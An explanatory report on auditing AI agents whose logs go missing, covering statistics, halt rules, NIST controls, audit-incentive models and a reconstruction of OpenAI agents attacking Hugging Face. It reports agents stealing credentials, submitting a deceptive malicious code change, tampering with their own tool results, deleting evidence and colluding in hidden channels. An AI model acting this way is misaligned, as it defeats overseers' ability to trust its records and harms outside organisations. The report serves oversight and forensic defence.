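A firm can calculate its rate of harmful runs from complete logs alone if all the other logs were lost by accident, because the complete logs are then a fair sample. The rate is unreliable if some logs are missing because of what they would have shown, which statisticians call data missing not at random.

In the example with 1% accidental loss, six of the 20 harmful runs have no log. Even if reviewers recognise every harmful run in the remaining logs, they count 14 in about 9,900, a rate of 0.14% instead of the true 0.20%. Collecting a year of logs would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce its bias.

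The bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two versions of an agent each complete 5,000 runs a week, ten of them harmful. The old version never hides its logs, while the new one hides the logs of eight harmful runs. The new version looks five times as safe in the surviving logs, so the firm might replace the old version with it.

The firm can report the rate more honestly as a range, calculating it once as if all the missing runs were harmless and again as if all were harmful. With 1% accidental loss, the range is 0.14% to 1.2%. With 0.1%, it is 0.14% to 0.30%. Using other records to review a random sample of the missing runs would narrow the range further.

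### Deciding what to do with the run

The firm can base its decision on what is missing, what the agent could reach, and whether an independent record covers the missing part. In this table, "outside systems" means email, payments, customer data and anything else the agent could damage beyond its own workspace:

| What is missing | What the agent could reach | Independent record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
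| Reasoning, which the provider withholds from every run | Anything | Yes or no | Continue |
| Reasoning, which similar runs have | An isolated copy of files | Yes or no | Continue |
| Reasoning, which similar runs have | Outside systems | Yes | Continue if the records of actions match |
| Reasoning, which similar runs have | Outside systems | No | Hold until staff find the cause |
| Some actions | An isolated copy of files | Yes or no | Continue, but inspect the files before anyone uses them |
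| Some actions | Outside systems | Yes | Hold and review from other records |
| Some actions | Outside systems | No | Hold, and withdraw access if the deadline passes without an explanation |
| Everything | An isolated copy of files | Yes or no | Hold, discard the copy and start the task again |
| Everything | Outside systems | Yes | Hold and review from other records |
| Everything | Outside systems | No | Withdraw access |

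Missing reasoning matters least because the firm can still check what the agent did. The agent's access during a gap often matters more than the gap's length. If the record is missing two hours of edits to an isolated copy, the firm may only need to repeat the edits, but even a ten-second gap could hide a payment if the agent could make payments.

The independent record has to cover the kind of action that may be missing from the log. Suppose an agent that handles supplier invoices has a 12-minute gap in its log. The bank's record shows two payments in that time, and both match approved invoices, so the question of payments is settled. If the agent could also read customer data, the reviewer needs the database's access log before releasing the hold, because the bank's record doesn't cover data access.

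Withdrawing access means cancelling the run's credentials and changing any other passwords or keys it could have read. This is a precaution and does not imply that the agent did anything wrong. A new run with fresh credentials can often finish the task.

If the run has already ended, the firm can hold its results, for example by keeping new code out of the product or delaying a report. It should also cancel any credentials that still work, since the run may have left behind a scheduled job that could use them.

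The earlier rule for halting a run, which compares the cost of a halt with the expected loss, can settle doubtful cases. With a 5.8% risk of losing $10,000, the expected loss is $580, so a halt that costs $200 is worthwhile. During the outage, the expected loss on the same $10,000 is about $74, so the agent could continue. An agent that could cause more than about $27,000 of damage should still stop, because its expected loss would exceed the $200 cost of a halt.

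### Stopping agents when logging fails

While a logging failure is still in progress, someone has to decide what to do about all the affected runs together. Control AU-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, covers this situation. It was written for computer systems in general, but its options also suit agents.

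The basic control requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time when logging fails, and to take any further actions it has chosen, though it may choose none. Optional additions include a warning before log storage fills up and a limit on network traffic when the logger can't keep up. Another requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, after specified failures, unless another way of logging exists.

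NIST leaves these choices to each organisation because a shutdown can interrupt essential work. In practice, the choices differ. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* requires its systems either to overwrite the oldest records or to shut down automatically. Tenable's *CCI 000140*, a list of security checks, includes a rule that a version of Apple's macOS should shut down if auditing fails. The same list requires PostgreSQL, a widely used database, to be configurable to overwrite its oldest records first.

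Overwriting old records is a poor choice for agent logs because an agent can generate new entries very quickly. If storage holds a million entries and a faulty script writes 1,000 a second, all the earlier entries will be overwritten in about 17 minutes. An agent could also do this deliberately to erase its history.

A full shutdown prevents unrecorded actions but can cost more than it saves. The hypothetical firm starts about 60 runs an hour. If logging fails for an hour and each halt costs $200, stopping all 60 runs costs $12,000. Letting them continue would cause an expected loss of $1,200 at the usual rate of one harmful run in 500. If three of the 60 could each cause a loss of $500,000, stopping only those three costs $600 and avoids an expected loss of about $3,000.

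When logging fails, a partial shutdown is usually the best response. The harness can let agents keep working on isolated files while it blocks payments, external email and deletions. It should also block reads of sensitive data, because once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that. A harness that already waits for storage to confirm a log entry before each consequential action will block these actions automatically.

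The calculation assumes that agents are no more likely to cause harm when logging is down. That may be wrong if an agent caused the logging failure, as some agents in METR's investigation apparently did by crashing their machines. If the share of harmful runs rose tenfold during the failure, the expected loss would equal the cost of a full shutdown. A failure that follows suspicious activity therefore justifies stopping every agent on the affected system.

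A second log can reduce downtime when the main log fails. NIST allows a temporary replacement to cover only some of the main log's functions, so the firm could keep a small backup log for payments, emails and deletions. Writing entries to the agent's own machine until the main storage recovers would be cheaper, but the agent may be able to change them. NIST's catalogue has a separate control for keeping audit records on a physically different system, so that an intruder who takes over one system does not also control its records.

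An automatic shutdown also gives an attacker an easy way to interrupt the business, since filling one disk could stop every agent. Giving each group of agents its own logging limit would confine the damage, and a warning when storage runs low would prevent many accidental shutdowns.

### When hiding a record pays

How an organisation treats gaps in its logs also affects how many gaps it will have. Suppose a team loses access to its agents for a month because its log shows an unauthorised deletion, while a team with no log gets a reminder. Managers then have a reason to keep as few records as possible, and they can do so without deleting anything themselves, by setting a short retention period or turning off a logging setting.

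A similar problem can arise when a developer trains an agent with rewards. If the developer deducts 1,000 points for a detected violation but only cancels the score for a lost log, an agent that has broken a rule scores higher by losing its log. The agent benefits from hiding the record whenever the penalty for a gap, plus any points it gives up to create the gap, is smaller than the penalty for what the record would show.

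Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this as an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much effort to spend on hiding the unauthorised one. The provider audits some runs at random and sets the penalty. Let *G* be the agent's gain from the violation after the cost of hiding it, *d* the chance that an audit still finds it, and *S* the penalty. The violation does not pay if the share of runs audited is at least

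*G* / (*d* × *S*).

In an invented example, a violation gains an agent 10 points and carries a penalty of 1,000. If the agent does not hide it and audits always find it, auditing 1% of runs is enough to cancel the expected gain. If the agent can give up 4 points to conceal the violation and cut an audit's chance of detecting it to 10%, its net gain falls to 6 points, but the share of runs that must be audited rises to 6 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 6%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points would lower that share to 0.6%.

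If the agent can erase the evidence completely for 4 points, *d* is zero and the method fails. The agent still gains 6 points, whatever the penalty or number of audits. This is the most important result for logging because it means a developer can't make up for erasable evidence with harsher penalties.

Stronger audits can also make the remaining violations harder to find. Suppose 20 agents break a rule, the firm audits 10% of runs, and an audit finds a violation 90% of the time. Each violation has a 9% chance of detection. The firm then raises the audit rate to 30%, which deters 12 of the agents. The other eight hide their actions so well that an audit finds a violation only 20% of the time, and the chance of detection falls to 6%. Gans and Holden add that the remaining violations may do more harm to outsiders. A fall in detected violations therefore doesn't show how many remain or how serious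 they are.

Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every kind of agent if evidence survives the agent's attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. *Blindfold* (2026) also examines how agents might learn of an audit, and identifies the problem as arising when an agent can still change its behaviour after runs are selected for audit. A firm can avoid this by selecting runs only after they finish. It should also record every run in full until then, because if it logs only one run in ten and an agent can tell which, the agent knows when it can act without being recorded.

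Gans and Holden conclude that in the Hugging Face incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it, and that the penalty and the timing of the check were at fault. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the grader gave credit only for a correct answer. The worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing at most the credit for the task. Breaking the rules was therefore never worse for them than stopping, and agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose.

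Giving an agent credit for reporting that it can't solve a task would reduce its incentive to cheat. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a disqualified run earns 0, and reporting failure earns 4. Cheating then gives a higher expected score than reporting failure only if the chance of detection is below 60%. If the agent could give up 4 points to erase all the evidence, cheating would still earn it 6, so the credit would have to be at least 6. The developer would also have to prevent agents from collecting the credit on tasks they could have solved.

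The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its results describe agents that understand the audit odds and choose whatever scores best, which real models may not do. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty need not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's resources to do so. Most firms use models that another company trained, so they can't set the penalties in training. They can still make concealment harder by storing logs where agents can't reach them and by requiring two people to approve the deletion of audit records, which is one of NIST's optional controls.

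### How US courts treat lost electronic records

Courts face a similar problem when a party to a lawsuit no longer has an email or a file that the other side needs. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. The text in *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016) covers records that a party should have preserved for litigation but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps, and that nobody can restore or replace. The court's response then depends on harm and intent:

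| What the court finds | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other party's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm |
| The party intended to deprive the other of the information | Presume that the record was unfavourable, or instruct the jury about such a presumption |

Before the current version of the rule took effect in 2015, several federal appeals courts let judges presume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if the party had only been negligent, according to *Rule 37(e)*. The revised rule ended this for electronic records but left the law on physical evidence unchanged. Once a court finds that a party intended to deprive the other side of the information, it no longer needs proof that the loss harmed the other side. *Amended Rule 37(e)* adds that judges can't use state law or a court's inherent powers to avoid making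 the required findings.

According to the rule's official note, quoted in Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery*, the reason for the distinction is that even gross negligence does not logically support the inference that the lost evidence was unfavourable. A careless company loses records that would have helped it as well as records that would have harmed it.

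A gap in the log raises the risk from 0.2% to 5.8% when its cause is unknown. Finding the cause can do more to resolve a case than knowing only that there is a gap. If staff establish that a full disk destroyed the log regardless of what the agent did, the risk returns to 0.2%. If they establish that the agent hid the log, the risk is far above 5.8%. In the example it is 100%, because agents hide their logs only in harmful runs.

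Under the rule, a court first asks whether the lost information is available elsewhere. Mondaq reports that in Hubbard v. Crow, a dispute over an unedited podcast recording, the court refused sanctions because the party requesting them had not shown that the recording could not be restored or replaced. A firm should likewise look for other records before it draws conclusions from a missing log.

The comparison is limited because courts judge past events and can take months, while a firm may have minutes to decide whether an agent should keep its access to a bank account. The firm doesn't need proof of intent to pause the agent. It can follow the rule's structure by taking protective steps based on risk and assigning blame only when there is evidence of intent.

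### The objection that strict rules punish honest failures

Most of the cost of holding every run with a missing log falls on people who did nothing wrong. In a normal week, the hypothetical firm would hold 106 runs, about 100 of them harmless, at $200 each, for a total of about $21,000. Teams with old equipment would suffer most. Some might stop reporting gaps, or log so much that the records become a privacy risk.

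The old text of Rule 37(e) addressed a similar concern by generally protecting parties from sanctions when the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system destroyed information, as e-Discovery Team's marked-up copy shows. Allman (2024) argues in *Rule 37(e)(2)(B) Intent to Deprive* that a finding of intent is necessary under the present rule when there is a plausible risk of overreacting to negligence.

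A hold protects the firm without blaming anyone. Even if reviewers working from other records caught only half of the six harmful runs, they would save about $30,000, more than the holds cost. The delay also gives teams a reason to repair their loggers. Cutting accidental log losses from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the holds from 106 to 16 a week and save about $18,000.

Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. The team that controls the logging can reasonably bear it, since that team can add a second record and the people affected by its agents usually can't. If the provider or a central system caused the loss, the firm should bear the uncertainty instead of the team.

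The firm can also make accidental failures faster to resolve. If staff can confirm the cause and the independent records match, a reviewer could release the run within minutes. Teams that report a gap before the automatic checks find it could have their runs reviewed first. For runs with access to payments or customer data, a plausible cause should not be enough on its own, because an agent or a person trying to hide something could fake a crash.

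Penalties should depend on conduct. If a team loses one log to a disk failure, the fault just needs to be repaired. A team that repeatedly ignores storage warnings may have to give up its agents' access to sensitive systems until it fixes the problem. The penalty for deliberately deleting a record should be at least as severe as the penalty for the worst conduct the record could plausibly have shown. Otherwise, anyone with something serious to hide would still gain by deleting the record.

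## Reconstructing what an agent did

Before a firm can release a hold or decide whether anyone deserves a penalty, it has to establish what the agent did. The evidence usually comes from several systems, some of which may belong to other organisations. Investigators can work through it in this order:

1. Preserve records before they expire.
2. List every system the agent could touch.
3. Collect the records and sort them by writer.
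4. Align the clocks.
5. Match actions to effects.
6. Mark each finding with its source.
7. List the effects that nobody can explain.
8. Estimate what is still missing.

Preservation comes first because investigators can correct a wrong match later but can't bring back a deleted log.

### One email followed through the steps

In an earlier example, the mail gateway delivered an email to a consultant at 14:09:05 that was missing from the document agent's log.

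Staff start with whatever will disappear soonest. A restart clears a machine's memory, a reset removes a container's recent files, and the gateway may delete its log after 30 days. Before anyone repairs the system, staff should suspend automatic deletion, copy the records and hash each copy, so they can later show that nobody changed it. When OpenAI replaced its package store on 6 July, it erased the agents' earlier message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date.

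The list of systems should come from the agent's permissions, credentials and network routes, because a list based on the action log would omit anything the log missed. The document agent can use the folder, the mail gateway and a command line, and it may reach other machines from the command line. Investigators should expect the list to grow. METR ran one search for agents that communicated outside the main message board and another for deleted messages, and the second search revealed a channel the first had missed.

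Sorting records by the system that wrote them keeps investigators from counting the same evidence twice. If a dashboard copies its data from the harness's log, its agreement with that log is not additional evidence. In the email case, the harness, the operating system and the gateway each wrote their own records.

Investigators align the clocks using events that appear in more than one record. Suppose the harness logged the three matched emails at 14:02:50, 14:07:21 and 14:16:02, and the gateway logged each one 40 seconds earlier. The harness's clock is then probably 40 seconds ahead. The gateway logged the email to the consultant at 14:09:05, which would be 14:09:45 on the harness's clock. The agent's log shows that it started a script at 14:09:30 and that the script was still running at 14:09:45. Without the correction, the email would seem to have left 25 seconds before the script began.

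The investigators then look for a record that connects the script to the email. If the operating system logged a connection from the script to the gateway one second before the delivery, and the login records show nobody else using the account, the script is the best explanation. The email did not appear in the action log because the log contains only a single entry for the script.

Matching also guards against the opposite error, counting an attempt as an effect. METR reconstructed about 110,000 messages from the agents' transcripts, but the message board contained only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR believes some of the surplus were duplicates and more were messages the agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long.

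The written findings should keep direct records apart from inferences:

| Finding | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant's email left at 14:09:05 | Mail gateway | Independent record |
| The agent started a script 15 seconds earlier | Action log, with the clock corrected | The harness's record |
| The script connected to the gateway | Operating system log | Independent record, if the agent could not change it |
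| The script sent the email | Match of the three records | Inference |
| The agent wanted the consultant to have the file | Reasoning log | The agent's claim |

If someone later shows that the agent could edit the operating system's log, the investigators can see at once which findings to reconsider.

Some effects will have no explanation. If a file in the folder changed at 14:11 and no record shows a write to it, the investigators should list the change as unexplained rather than attribute it to the script just because the script ran at about the same time. Several unexplained effects within a few minutes may mean the agent used a route nobody recorded.

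### How METR reconstructed the times

METR's investigation of the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed many of these steps on a much larger scale. The team, which included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. It worked mainly from the roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, from which it recovered more than 70,000 messages and files.

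The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a web page with the current time in its header. It estimated the times in between by assuming that each step took the same amount of time.

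Suppose an agent printed the time at step 100, at 10:00, and again at step 140, at 10:20. If every step took the same time, each took 30 seconds and step 110 happened at 10:05. But if step 101 was a 15-minute download and the other steps took equal time, step 110 happened at about 10:16.

METR tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These tests make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster, and times are easier to estimate when another known time is close by.

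The team also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR believed it already knew ten of these times, and it was correct to within seconds. It had estimated the other ten, and those estimates were correct to within a few minutes. Twenty checks are enough to rule out a systematic fault, such as a wrong time zone, but too few to find rare errors of several hours.

Such errors matter most when investigators ask which agent did something first. Three agents appeared to have altered their own tool results before the agent whose method later spread to others did so. METR could not tell whether the three had found the method earlier or its timestamps were wrong.

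### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

The first set of transcripts was a poor sample. OpenAI had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test the set, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set, and OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search.

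OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. A search for signs of intrusion had therefore missed most of what the agents did in the intrusion.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It used a simpler selection rule, taking the evaluation's runs from 7 to 13 July whose text contained the message board's address. The wider set changed both the totals and the findings. METR learned only during this visit that agents had succeeded in altering some tool results in their transcripts.

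METR then traced another 100 random messages, using an AI analyst to search the transcripts. For 93 of them, the analyst found the exact action that produced the message. For six more, it found only the agent. In some of these cases the transcript ended before the agent posted the message, and in two a container reset had erased the activity. (METR's appendix lists seven messages for which only the agent was found, which brings the total to 101, so one of the counts appears to be off by one.)

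METR concludes from this that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity in that week, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. A separate calculation from the length of the resets suggests that the resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing.

These are reasonable best estimates, but they come from a sample of only 100 messages. Finding 93 of them is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and finding the agent for 99 is compatible with about 95% to nearly 100%. The test also covers only activity on that message board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from the transcripts, and sampling the board's messages could not reveal it.

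### Estimating what two records both missed

METR's test worked in one direction, from the board to the transcripts. If investigators have two records of the same kind of event, they can check each against the other and estimate how many events appear in neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose a harness logged 940 actions, the operating system logged 950, and 900 appear in both. The investigators have then seen 940 + 950 − 900 = 990 different actions. The harness's log contains 900 of the operating system's 950, or 94.7%. If it also contains 94.7% of all actions, the total is

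940 × 950 / 900 = about 992.

About two actions are therefore missing from both records.

The calculation assumes that the two records miss actions independently. That assumption fails if the same cause removes an action from both. Suppose a full disk stopped both logs for a minute while the agent took another 50 actions. The three counts stay at 940, 950 and 900, so the estimate stays at 992, although the true total is now about 1,042.

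The estimate can also fail without any outage, because some actions are hard for both systems to record. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are ordinary tool calls and 100 take place inside scripts. Each log independently captures 99% of the tool calls but only 10% of the actions inside scripts. The investigators would see about 919 actions, and the formula would also give a total of about 919, so they would conclude that almost nothing was missing when about 81 actions were.

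Investigators can reduce this problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of action. For the tool calls, both the estimate and the true number are 900. For the scripts, each log has about ten actions and only about one appears in both, which gives an estimate of around 100. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single match, but it shows that most of the scripts' actions are missing from both logs.

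Matching errors also affect the estimate. If investigators miss ten of the 900 pairs, the estimate rises from 992 to 1,003, because they count each missed pair as two separate actions. If the two logs cover different things, such as emails in one and payments in the other, there will be few matches and the estimate will be far too high.

A shared cause can be deliberate, since an agent that controls a machine may be able to delete an action from both the harness's log and the operating system's log. The calculation is more useful when the second record comes from a different organisation, such as a bank, because a fault or an intruder is less likely to affect both records. Even then, investigators should treat the result as a lower estimate of what is missing unless they have good evidence that the records fail independently.

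### AI analysts and their errors

METR's team could not have read all 1,300 transcripts unaided. It describes them as often many millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all of them. The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour and point out passages for people to read. It used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

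These AI analysts made errors that the team did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, and METR judged three to six of them to be real. An early search for deception missed the altered tool results, which the team found only through follow-up work and a search aimed at tampering.

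METR also found that the analysts were credulous and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not clearly explain that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

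Investigators can have one analyst read only the agents' actions and another read everything, including the agents' reasoning, then examine the cases where the two disagree. If they hid the reasoning from all their analysts, as Anthropic does with its monitor, they would lose the best evidence of motive. Each analyst should cite the exact entry behind every claim. Investigators can estimate how much the analysts miss by giving them transcripts that contain known events.

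A large volume of analysis creates another bottleneck. METR's analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the team did not have time to read and use much of what three of the 12 searches produced. The team acknowledges that it had to rely substantially on the analysts. It thinks a capable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but such an investigation would not have been feasible in six days.

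Hugging Face also used AI analysts, which it ran over a log of more than 17,000 events (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, according to a passage that Willison quotes. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-source model, for the investigation (Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026). METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. A firm should therefore decide in advance which model will read its logs after an attack, and test that the model accepts logs containing attack commands.

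### Limits on METR's scope and independence

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These included which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. The questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

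The end date also weakened one of the answers within the agreed scope. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the message board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, partly because they had little reason to, but it could not check because it had no transcripts from those later days.

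METR calls its work independent and took no payment, although it accepted the computing credits. Its disclosures are reason to be cautious about the word "independent". METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and depended on the company to supply the data it requested. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they were not. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the engagement. It limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. It also redacted parts of the method for estimating the activity lost in resets, so outsiders can't fully check the 3% to 4% figure.

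METR also acknowledges that it wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and says the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

METR found a serious gap in the first set of evidence, asked for more, and received enough to close most of it. Its account of what agents on the message board did during that week is therefore fairly reliable. The account is less useful for judging how OpenAI handled the incident, which METR did not examine. Checking the account further would require records that OpenAI did not supply.

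### Joining OpenAI's and Hugging Face's inquiries

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it had some of those records, which showed the attacker's actions, but it did not know which model was behind them. On 19 July, OpenAI found suspicious activity in its own research systems but had not yet connected it to the breach.

A set of credentials linked the two inquiries. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace credentials that its own investigators had found. Willison recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the breach.

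An access credential is a long random string, so two organisations are very unlikely to find the same one by chance. But the agents had found Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where anyone else could have found them too. The match therefore connects both inquiries to the same credentials without proving who used them. Other details can help to settle that:

| Detail | What OpenAI's side had | What Hugging Face could check | How the match could mislead |
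|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Credentials found by its investigators | Whether the attacker had used them | They were public, so someone else could have used them |
| Hostname | An agent's reasoning on 11 July, quoting the name of a production machine | Whether that machine existed and what it did at that time | The agent could have copied the name from another agent's message |
| Account | Transcripts showing which accounts' credentials agents used | What each account did, and when | The account's real owner may have been active too |

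The hostname is the strongest evidence of the three because an outsider normally couldn't learn an internal machine's name. METR quotes an agent discovering it at about 04:40 on 11 July, in data that Hugging Face's server had returned. If Hugging Face's log shows the same machine returning data to the same account at that time, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Organisations can compare such details without exposing them if each one hashes its credentials individually and shares only the hashes. This is safer than hashing email addresses, because nobody can guess a long random credential and check it against the hashes.

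Comparing records also reveals discrepancies. OpenAI describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, while METR describes an agent that found two working credentials that day. The accounts may describe the same agent but count different things, or there may have been two discoveries. A summary that merged them without naming its sources would hide this uncertainty.

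Hugging Face's own reconstruction contains about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, according to a passage from its timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents had used another company's code sandbox as a base, and Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from the logs they left there.

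METR dates the first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July, but the first action Hugging Face recorded was on 9 July. Agents gained control of the sandbox that day, so Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions probably includes their preparations there, which would explain the earlier date. The count is a minimum because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

### Evidence left on public services

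People without access to either company's systems have also reconstructed parts of the attack. The largest such effort is Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026. Three of its authors work at Parse, a startup whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. While investigating that attempt, they found a scan of a dozen shortened web links. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link.

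When the team joined the fragments, one chain formed a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's package store. The team then collected the shortener's links from the days of the attack and found almost a million that the agents had made. It assembled more than 80,000 payloads of code and data from these links.

The links showed several things that neither company had made public, including that agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and tried to delete evidence of their actions. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

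That confirmation matters because the links alone can't show who made them. They also can't show whether a script ran or what it achieved. An agent could store a script and never use it, or store the same one many times, so the 80,000 payloads can't be compared with Hugging Face's 17,600 actions. Hugging Face described the payloads as duplicates of ones it already had, which suggests that its record of the scripts was fairly complete, but the company has not published how many it compared.

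SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), written by a security vendor, reconstructs a smaller part of the attack from two public repositories where agents had stored their tools and results. The vendor's monitoring had automatically listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. They cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, so they can't show what was typical of the whole attack.

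But those objects have exact upload times from a clock outside OpenAI, which METR's transcripts lacked. The last upload was at 01:38:36 UTC on 12 July. METR estimated that a large share of the agents stopped at around 01:30 that night. The two times come from different organisations and different methods, so their agreement makes METR's estimate more credible.

Another analysis, *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, used a public repository that had automatically saved some of the agents' code. It found that agents had used a Hugging Face staff member's stolen credential to write their scripts' results to a public repository. Some of those results are encrypted. Investigators should keep encrypted files because the key may turn up later. Swarm traces found the keys to some encrypted payloads in other chains of links.

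Nobody designed these services to keep evidence, and all of this material could have disappeared before anyone looked. A firm investigating its own agent should therefore search public services early and save what it finds. It should also tell the affected organisations before it publishes. Swarm traces gave Hugging Face four days' notice and removed credentials, personal data and details of its infrastructure from the released data.

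### What investigators can't recover

Even a complete list of an agent's actions would not show why it took them. Hugging Face had the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and in the passage that Schneier quotes, it inferred that they were trying to steal the evaluation's solutions. METR had the reasoning and concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Either motive would lead an agent to search for the same files, so Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from the actions alone.

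Even a surviving reasoning log may not show why an agent acted as it did. METR could not determine why some agents believed that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs they had to attack, and it could not interpret some of the agents' phrases. If the reasoning is lost, investigators should list the motives that fit the actions and say which records would distinguish between them, rather than report the most natural human motive as a finding.

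Running the agent again can show what it might have done, but can't prove what it did. A model's output usually varies between runs, even with the same instruction, and the surroundings will also have changed, for example because a web page is different or a file has gone. Suppose investigators restore the document agent's folder, run the same task 20 times in isolation, and find that the agent emails the consultant in seven of the runs. That shows the agent can do this without outside interference, but doesn't prove that it did so on the day in question. If it had sent the email in none of the 20 runs, that wouldn't have ruled out the possibility.

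A rerun may also be impossible. METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. A single agent's run also depended on messages from hundreds of others, so access to the model alone would not have been enough to reproduce it. A firm that wants to be able to rerun an agent should save the model version, the instructions, the tool results and the state of the workspace.

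Investigators can also ask an agent to explain itself, but they should check its answer against other evidence, as they would a witness's testimony. A model questioned the next day has only the records that someone gives it. If the email to the consultant is missing from the log, the model may deny sending it or, once told that the gateway delivered it, invent a plausible reason for sending it. "Which files did the script read?" is a more useful question than "Why did you do it?" because investigators can check the answer.

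An agent's account can be wrong even while the agent is still running. Two of the messages in METR's sample of 100 came from an agent that lost its memory of them when its container was reset. When the agent later found them on the board, it wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.
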